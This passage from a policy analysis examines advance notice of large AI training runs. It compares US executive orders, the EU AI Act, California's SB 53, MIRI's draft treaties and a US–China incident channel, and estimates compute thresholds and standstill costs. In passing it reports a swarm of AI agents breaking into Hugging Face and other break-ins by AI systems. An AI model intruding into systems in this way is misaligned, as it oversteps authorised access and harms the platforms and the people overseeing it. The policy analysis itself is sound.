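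Belfield would publish some of the information and give the more sensitive part to trusted recipients such as home governments. A home government can question the company, help protect it and make laws that bind it, while a rival government can do none of this and might use the location of the machines to plan a theft. The case for telling an international agency is therefore weaker than the case for telling a home government, unless the agency can keep the details from some of its members.

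### The case for waiting

The best argument for later reports is that nobody can fully predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Belfield concedes that scaling laws are not exact and that training can produce surprises. A forecast may help testers decide which tests to prepare, but they have to run the tests to learn what the model can do. Post-training can then add further abilities. A report on the finished model can describe what testers found, which is more useful to a government than what the company expected months earlier.

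Plans are also unreliable. On Erben and colleagues' timetable, a company has little more than design ideas and an approximate budget several months before training starts. A notice early enough to help testers plan may therefore describe a model the company never trains. Testers could also reserve people and machines for a run that is then delayed by several months. Reports of finished runs avoid this problem and are easier to check.

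The start of training may also be the wrong event to watch. A finished but unused model can do damage only if someone steals it. Most of the harm comes when people outside the company start to use the model, or when the company uses it internally. A developer may hold a model back for months after training, or use an early version while still improving it, so the start date is a poor guide to when either kind of use begins. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before such an event, a government would want to know what the agents can access and who can switch them off. The company could report this shortly before it starts using them, regardless of when training began.

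These objections are strong against using early notices to forecast what a model will do, but weaker against using them as a record, because a report written after the run cannot contain a prediction made before it. A later report also comes too late for anyone to stop the run or change its data, and can come too late to prevent an incident. The intrusion in Australia, for example, happened during an exercise that was partly training, before any release.

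A company could report twice, sending a brief notice shortly before training starts and describing the model's abilities once it has tested them. Belfield's argument about accountability needs both reports, since someone has to compare the promise with the result. The disadvantages are more paperwork and the risk that officials will treat an early forecast as a finding.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

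The United States recently proposed an alert system to China that resembles advance notice but serves a different purpose. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed holding official talks on AI but did not formally agree to them. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

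The two presidents accepted the idea in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

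The statements leave out almost everything an official would need to use the channel. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what the two sides would tell each other. Two months later, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

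A hotline proposed by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University better illustrates what such a channel could do. As Baptista and Chen describe it, one government could tell the other that a strange AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treated it as deliberate. Launch notices serve the same purpose for missiles, but they are sent before the launch, while a hotline message would have to come after the operation had begun. A notice of a training plan would work differently from both.

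| | Warning of an incident | Notice of a training plan |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | Something has gone wrong, or may appear to have | A company intends to start a run above an agreed size |
| When the sender can know | Once the incident has begun, and sometimes much later | Days to months before the start |
| How soon the recipient may have to react | Within minutes | Within weeks |
| What silence could mean | The sender did not know, or did not think the incident serious enough | No covered run is planned, or someone has broken the rule |

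Officials sending an incident warning have to admit a failure and decide that it is serious enough to report, and both give them a reason to hesitate. A compute threshold removes most of that judgement, so an unreported run above it is a clear breach if it comes to light. Officials may also not know about an incident. Al-Sayed writes that some recent break-ins by AI systems became public only because the companies responsible reported them.

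An incident channel also works only if the other side answers. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, as Lim and Kok recall, and Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Training notices would avoid this problem because they don't need a reply. They could also help the incident channel, since offices that exchange routine messages every month know whom to contact and whether the equipment works.

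### What is known of the November talks

Before the talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he presented the dialogue as a way to guard against misunderstanding and said the two countries would keep competing. China's public summary did not list these topics.

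Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions neither the incident channel nor training runs. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). It is unclear from these accounts whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue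 or settled how the channel will work.

Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, classed these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which she defines as voluntary and non-binding. She argued against judging them as arms control. They do not restrain AI development in either country, change the balance of power between them, or include any means of verification or enforcement. Her definition fits the Hague Code better than the 1988 agreement.

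The same distinction applies to training notices. A rule that only requires governments to tell each other about large runs would be a confidence-building measure, even if a treaty made it compulsory. If the recipient could block a run, the rule would become a form of arms control, and each government would want proof that the other was complying. A designer who wants the power to stop runs therefore cannot rely on the success of launch notices as a precedent, because they require much less of the countries that send them.

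### Whether training plans could use the channel

Experts' proposals for the channel and the dialogue mostly concern emergencies. Besides the hotline, Jiang wants a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would require a human decision before any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests named contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. As reported, none of these four suggestions would have one government tell the other about a planned training run. Belfield's other proposal, for AI safety institutes to share such plans, comes closer, but he thought the resulting agency was unlikely to include China.

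There is some precedent for adding training plans to an existing channel, since Washington and Moscow agreed on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers first and added launch notices a year later. The centres use short, standard messages. Al-Sayed thinks that agreeing on what such a message about AI should contain would make both governments work out technical and organisational questions they have so far left open. She also argues that a channel on this model is pointless unless governments regulate AI companies. This applies especially to training plans, since a government can hardly pass on a plan that no company has to show it.

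The two governments would also have specific reasons to refuse. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If China announced the compute and location of its largest runs, American officials could estimate how many chips Chinese companies had obtained despite the restrictions. In September, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying US models by training on their output, which China denies. The United States may therefore not want to tell China when the next model worth copying will be ready. A notice stating only that a run above an agreed size will start within a given month would reveal less, but it would also give testers much less information.

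## Rules and proposals that already ask for early notice

Governments can exchange training plans only if they first obtain them from the companies. The Biden administration began asking American companies for such plans in 2023, and the European Union has required early notice of some models since August 2025. Most other recent rules tie their deadlines to a later event, usually the model's release. Two draft treaties go further and would require permission before training starts.

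### The American rule that never took effect

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company developing an especially powerful model or that had shown it intended to. The companies had to describe current and planned training, how they protected it from spies and saboteurs, who held the finished weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the department settled on a better definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order.

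The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using this power. But the order did not set how far in advance a company had to report a run. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a timetable in September 2024.

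The proposed rule would have required companies to notify the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October if they were carrying out a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP or planned to do so in the next six months. They would also have had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were large enough for the rule to affect them.

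The lead time would have depended on when a company planned the run. Suppose a developer decides in March to start a run on 1 December. Its April notice covers only the period to 15 October, so the run first appears in the July notice, four and a half months before the start, and again in October. Any run planned at least six months ahead would have appeared in two notices, first three to six months before the start and then, with a better estimate, within the last three months.

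A developer that planned a run late could have started it without giving early notice. If it decided on 20 July to start on 1 September, it would have just missed one reporting date, and the next would have fallen six weeks after the run began. The rule also left each company to judge when an idea had become a plan.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it held back innovation, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department never adopted the proposed rule, so nobody knows how well the quarterly notices would have worked. A reporting duty is fragile when it rests on an executive order. Trump ended this one in a day, whereas a party to the 1988 missile agreement must give 12 months' notice before it leaves.

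### The European two-week clock

The EU's AI Act has lasted longer because it is ordinary legislation. It sets special duties for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of the developer learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training starts.

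According to the Act's preamble, developers plan training and set aside computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%.

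Even so, the deadline depends on when the developer learns that it will cross the threshold, not on when training starts. A developer whose estimate shows this 20 days before the start must notify the Commission at least six days before the start. If the estimate comes five days before, the developer can wait until the run is nine days old, unless the Commission enforces the requirement to notify "without delay". A developer that expects to stay below the threshold but later adds more post-training than planned may not have to notify the Commission until months after the run began.

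The Commission could struggle to prove when a company first knew that a run would cross the threshold. On Erben and colleagues' timetable, the estimate improves in steps over the last weeks before the start, and a company near the threshold could claim that it first knew at any of those steps. A company planning a run ten times larger than the threshold could hardly claim doubt, since no reasonable error in the estimate would bring the total below 10²⁵. The uncertainty about timing therefore matters least for the largest runs, which are the ones governments most want to hear about.

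The duty to notify depends on where a company will offer its model. An American or Chinese company must notify the Commission about a run in its own country if it will place the model on the EU market, but not if it is training the model only for customers elsewhere. A company that has not decided where to offer its model could argue that the duty does not yet apply. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses that rival governments fear most. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model can become responsible for it if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

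A developer must send the Commission enough information to show that its model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require the start date of the run, which is the central fact in a launch notice. The developer can also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. It can start training without waiting for an answer.

Article 52 has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative if the developer fails to report it. The EU rule is the only one described here that is both in force and able to require notice before training.

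### The 2026 American framework and the Accord

The Trump administration chose to examine the most advanced models, often called frontier models, shortly before release. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The agencies also had to decide how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model", and then design a way for developers to give them early access to such models.

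Participation is voluntary. Developers that take part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a small group of early users that the government helps to choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance. Trump had rejected a stricter draft in May. The Next Web reports that the draft would have given the government formal authority to evaluate models and required a 90-day review, also counted back from release.

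The earliest contact under the framework comes when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development would be covered. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that developers can ask this, although the order sets no deadline for the reply. In principle a company could ask before training starts, but the answer depends on how well the model performs in cyber tests, and before training there is no model to test. Unlike a compute threshold, a rule that selects models by their abilities therefore cannot easily provide advance notice of training.

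The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a licensing system in practice. He found it unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American companies might need the framework changed before letting an international agency examine a model, though giving notice of a planned run would not require sharing a model.

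The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also doesn't ask companies to give notice of training. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

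Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor who assesses controls during training could well learn about a run while it is under way, or even before. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the Accord does not require anyone to pass that information to the American government or another country. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could in theory receive notices, but he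 gave no details of its powers or members.

### What California requires before training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Like Biden's order, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It applies to developers that have trained a model above this threshold, or have started training one and intend to pass it. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

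These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that is already covered must therefore have its framework in place when it begins another run, but it does not have to tell the state beforehand about the run, its size or its start date. A company planning its first run of this size has no duties under the Act until training begins.

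The reports the Act does require come later. Developers must publish information about a new model by the time they release it. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

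*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach could easily include notice of planned training, because California's SB 53 already uses a company's intended compute to decide whether the law applies. The law does not require companies to report that figure.

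### Amodei's wait after training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines five principles for American legislation, including "speed limits" to stop AI systems from taking over the whole process of building better AI. After it finished training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one.

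Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company may lengthen the wait over time and has delayed its next model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate because he thinks companies should stop the race to superintelligence.

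Amodei's proposal partly addresses the objection that the start of training is the wrong event to watch. Unlike the framework for review before release, a wait after training would give testers a fixed period to examine the finished model before the company relies on it for research. But they could use that period only if someone told them it had begun, and the end of training may be as hard to define as the start.

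A waiting period after each new model may slow AI progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which simulates how AI could speed up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by a total of 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers kept working with the previous model, which was only slightly weaker. The exact figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but the reason for the small effect would apply under many other forecasts.

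### Two drafts of a treaty

Authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have written two versions of a treaty that would control training directly. One appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Neither is in force, and the second acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

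The training article is similar in both. It divides runs into three groups by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without a report.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government of the country concerned must report the run to an international agency before it starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train, apart from exceptions that the agency grants for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, so that developers cannot greatly extend the large models that already exist.

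The runs that need a report are small by current standards. A group of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Llama 3.1 405B used roughly 40 times as much compute as the treaties would permit. The treaties would ban every run large enough to fall under the European rule or the old American one, so the reports would cover only smaller runs. They would mainly be used to police the ban and detect improvements in training methods that could make smaller runs dangerous.

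Both versions require far more than a launch notice does. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the agency's staff must be able to examine the data under supervision. If they cannot see enough, the agency can refuse the run. Once training starts, the agency may monitor it, demand saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency would also approve a set of small changes in advance, so a developer could make them during training and report each one without applying again.

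The versions differ most in how a developer gets permission. In the website's draft, the run can go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, so an overworked agency that forgot to reply would lose its chance to object. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, and a government's only remedy is to appeal to the agency's director or governing council.

In the second version, a run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the data centre. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either inspector can refuse, demand changes, or hold up the other country's project by not signing. These rules give each country strong assurance about the other, but they also let a quarrel on another subject interrupt permitted research. The dispute over missile defence did similar damage to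 the joint American–Russian data centre.

The drafts also differ on secrecy. Under the website's version, the agency keeps declarations to itself unless it finds that a run breaks the treaty. It must then give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves. The second version lets the agency share declarations with the United States and China so that each can check them independently. That makes deception harder, but each government would learn about the other's permitted research, and other members would not have the same access.

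In both cases, a notice is the first step in an approval rule that is part of a ban on larger runs. The second version justifies this structure by the same uncertainty about a model's abilities that leads supporters of later reports to wait for test results. The disagreement is about how much harm a single mistake could do. Waiting for results would be reckless if a newly trained model could cause a catastrophe before anyone tested it properly. But if developers can contain and test such a model, a ban on all large runs gives up a great deal to avoid a risk that later checks could manage.

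MIRI's proposal uses arms limits as its precedents, including a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These fit its aims better than launch notification would. But MIRI would introduce the agreement in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI work more open, and a simple exchange of training notices could fit into that first stage. The second version also requires at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but for training it requires only that the report come before the run.

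### How the rules compare

| Rule or proposal | Who reports to whom | What sets the timing | Does the report come before training? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developer to the US Commerce Department | Regular reports, with no fixed lead time | It covered planned runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Developer to the US Commerce Department | Four dates a year, each looking six months ahead | Usually; a late plan could miss the date | Never adopted |
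| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer to the European Commission | Two weeks from when the model meets the condition or the developer knows it will | Sometimes, depending on when the developer knows | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US federal framework (2026) | Developer to federal agencies, if it chooses | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | Complete but voluntary |
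| White House Accord (2026) | Auditors and internal teams to the company's board | Dates for setting up controls | No duty to report a run | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the public and the state | Release, three-monthly summaries and incidents | No | In force |
| Amodei's waiting period (2026) | Depends on the legislation | 60 to 90 days from the end of training | No | Proposed; Anthropic observes 14 days |
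| MIRI treaty, website version | Government to an international agency | Approval, or 30 days without a reply | Yes | Draft |
| MIRI treaty, second version | Government to an international agency | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Yes | Draft |

The Commerce Department's proposal comes closest to launch notification. A developer would have had to report a planned run on a known date and could then have started it without anyone's consent, just as the United States and Russia can launch a missile after giving notice. The proposal would be closer still if it set a minimum lead time for each run, which would catch late plans, and required the government to pass the notice to other countries. Article 52 is the nearest equivalent in force, but a developer can comply by giving notice after training has begun. The MIRI drafts are the only ones on the list that would require governments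 to report training to an international body, and they do so as part of a system that could forbid the run.

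## Choosing which runs to cover and how early to notify

The designer of an advance-notice rule has to choose a compute threshold, decide which event counts as the start of a run, and say how long before that event the notice must arrive. All three choices depend on how fast the largest data centres work. A threshold that took a month to reach in 2024 can now be reached in three days.

### How soon a run crosses a threshold

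Suppose each H100-equivalent chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. A cluster of 100,000 chips then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. A cluster of one million chips reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 7 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 2.9 days.

The table applies four possible rules to five runs, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the start of training as day 0. The quarterly report lists runs that have crossed the threshold since the previous report, so it can arrive up to three months after the crossing.

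| | 100,000 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 chips, 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 million chips, 10²⁶ | 1 million chips, 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 million chips, 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run crosses the threshold | Day 29 | Day 29 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Run ends | Day 29 | Day 145 | Day 3 | Day 14 | Day 145 |
| Notice 30 days ahead | Day −30 | Day −30 | Day −30 | Day −30 | Day −30 |
| Notice 24 hours ahead | Day −1 | Day −1 | Day −1 | Day −1 | Day −1 |
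| Report two weeks after crossing | Day 43 | Day 43 | Day 17 | Day 17 | Day 17 |
| Quarterly report | Day 29 to 120 | Day 29 to 120 | Day 3 to 94 | Day 3 to 94 | Day 3 to 94 |

A report due two weeks after a run crosses the threshold works well for very long runs. It arrives 102 days before the end of the longer run on 100,000 chips and 128 days before the end of the largest run on a million, but after the other three runs have finished. A million chips perform about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks, so a run on that many chips has to exceed the threshold by at least that much for the report to arrive during training. A run on 100,000 chips needs to exceed it by only a tenth as much. As clusters grow, this rule will therefore give warning of fewer runs before they end.

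### Checking the figures against late 2026

A million chips is a realistic size for the largest sites. *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. It lists a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, as having 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies 1.1 to 1.2 million for Colossus 2. On the same assumptions, Horinger would need about 36 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and Colossus 2 about two and a half. If the United States and China agreed to report runs two weeks after they crossed that threshold, China could often learn of an American run only after it had ended, while the United States learned of a similar Chinese run weeks before it ended.

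However, one run may not use a whole site. Epoch AI lists three companies using Colossus 2, and developers also need chips for experiments and answering users' questions. The assumed speed per chip could also be wrong. 100,000 chips would take 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve any of these times.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have since released stronger models, often without publishing how much compute they used, so the true record may be higher. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

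Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, even though developers had larger clusters and could have used them to finish sooner. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a developer that waited could use better chips and methods. The biggest runs will therefore probably still last months, so a report sent after a run crosses the threshold would reach the agency before the run ends. It would come too late only for somewhat smaller runs on very large clusters.

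This gap is likely to widen. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. Such a run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 28 hours. The same page projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Later estimates imply somewhat fewer, so growth may be a little slower than projected.

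### Setting the threshold

A low threshold produces more notices than anyone can use. Lee (2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) calculated that one site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. He expected Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026. A million chips could complete about 100 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP a month, many of which might be experiments. The same chips would take 25 seconds to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts to require reports.

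A threshold of 10²⁶ is more manageable. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above it by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is roughly one new model a week. The projection covers only notable models that developers have announced, and an agency would also receive notices of secret models and failed runs. Even if these tripled the total, a small staff could read the notices.

A fixed threshold becomes less selective over time. If the largest runs continue to grow fivefold a year, they will be ten times larger in about 17 months. The agency could instead cover every run above, say, a fifth of the largest one known, which today would also be 10²⁶ FLOP. This would keep the number of notices low, but a run of a given size might need a notice one year and not the next, even though the resulting model would be no safer.

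It could even be more capable. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. A rule meant to track a particular danger therefore needs a fixed or falling threshold, while one meant to track the most advanced models can let its threshold rise with the largest runs. An international rule should probably start at 10²⁶ operations and require the parties to review the figure every year.

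Electricity use is a poor substitute for FLOP, although it would be easier to observe. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 at 946, even though Colossus 2 has more computing capacity. A power threshold would favour developers with more efficient chips.

### What counts as the start

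Unlike a missile launch, a training project has no obvious starting moment. The rule could count from the developer's order for chips, but a company that owns its data centre may order them years before it plans a particular run. The moment a run crosses the threshold is more precise, but using it would let the developer give notice weeks after training began. The closest equivalent to a launch is the first step of pre-training, which the developer's logs record to the second. This definition fails for four kinds of project.

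Developers run many small trials before a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a company commits to long and expensive pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If every trial needed a notice, the agency would receive many reports on models that nobody intends to finish. But if trials were exempt, a developer could call the first weeks of its real run a trial and keep the results. The duty to notify should therefore depend on how far the developer will take the model. A trial that ends below the threshold needs no notice, but a developer that wants to continue a trial past the threshold must give notice and wait out the lead time before continuing.

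Continued training can take a model past the threshold even when no single run does. Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and now plans to add 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model will have used 1.1 × 10²⁶, but neither run is above 10²⁶. Published counts can miss such models too, since Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned variants separately. The rule can cover them by adding up all the compute used to train the model since its first training step. But once the total is above the threshold, every minor update would technically need a notice. To avoid this, the rule could require a further notice only when the developer plans to add a substantial amount of compute, such as a third of the earlier total, the fraction that the European guidelines use for models modified by another company.

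Long reinforcement learning can push a model over the threshold after pre-training. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, a threshold that counts only pre-training never applies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pre-training but says that countries may later need to cover post-training as well. Developers may also find reinforcement learning harder to forecast, since it can continue for as long as the model keeps improving. A developer that expects from the outset to pass the threshold should give notice before pre-training, and one that decides to do so later should give notice before the stage that will take the model past it.

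Finally, a developer may train one model at several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. For mid-2026, Epoch AI estimates about 140,000 H100-equivalents at Google's Omaha site, 160,000 at nearby Council Bluffs and 80,000 at Papillion. A run using all three would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than eight days, while the largest site alone would need 18 days. The developer should send one notice for the whole run, counting from the first step at any site, so that it can't avoid notification by treating the run as three parts that each fall below the threshold.

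These cases suggest defining the start as the first step of any training that the developer expects to take a model's total compute past the threshold, wherever the training happens and whatever the developer calls it. Unlike a pre-training threshold, this definition covers continued training and long reinforcement learning. Like the European rule, it depends on what the developer expects, but a company that expected to stay below the threshold would have to stop and give notice before crossing it.

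The definition also requires a record of a model's earlier training. A company that builds on another developer's released model may not know how much compute that developer used. It would need a published figure or an agreed estimate to work out whether it has to give notice.

### Notice during planning or a standstill

A 30-day lead time need not delay training. According to Erben and colleagues' timetable, a developer is usually still running small trials a month before training starts. It can send the notice then and continue preparing during the 30 days.

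The delay depends on how exact the notice has to be. Developers typically settle their final figures in the last two weeks before training. If the agency accepts only final figures, a developer that is ready to train must wait another two to four weeks, which makes the 30-day rule a mandatory standstill even if nobody intended one. If the agency accepts estimates, most developers can meet the same deadline without waiting.

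A designer might still want a standstill to give officials time to study the final plan. But a long one is hard to justify without an approval rule, since the developer could start when it ended, whatever the officials had concluded.

### What an idle month costs

Leaving 100,000 rented chips idle for 30 days at $2 an hour each would cost $144 million. Rental prices have been volatile. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for AI services surged. The increase brought the price to $2.35 an hour, according to Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*.

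More recent figures differ because they measure different things. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a November median of $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and cheaper models. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), published on the website of a company that rents out chips, cites a market median of about $3.39 for the H100 alone. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance.

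| Price per chip-hour | 100,000 chips idle for 30 days | 1 million chips idle for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | $115 million | $1.15 billion |
| $2.00 | $144 million | $1.44 billion |
| $2.35 | $169 million | $1.69 billion |
| $3.39 | $244 million | $2.44 billion |
| $5.97 | $430 million | $4.30 billion |

The most useful price range for renting an H100 is probably $2.35 to $3.39 an hour. At those prices, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a month would cost about $170 million to $245 million. Large developers may pay less under long contracts. Those that own their chips pay no rent, but they lose the income or research the chips could have produced.

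A uniform standstill would also burden short runs the most. Thirty idle days add about a fifth to the chip time of a 145-day run, but they last ten times as long as a three-day run.

In practice, few developers would leave the chips idle. They could use them to answer users' questions, test other designs or continue training a smaller model, and when chips are scarce they might rent them to someone else. These uses would reduce the direct cost, perhaps greatly, but developers would still lose by releasing a model a month late, especially if competitors in countries outside the agreement did not have to wait.

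### How nuclear inspectors moved a deadline earlier

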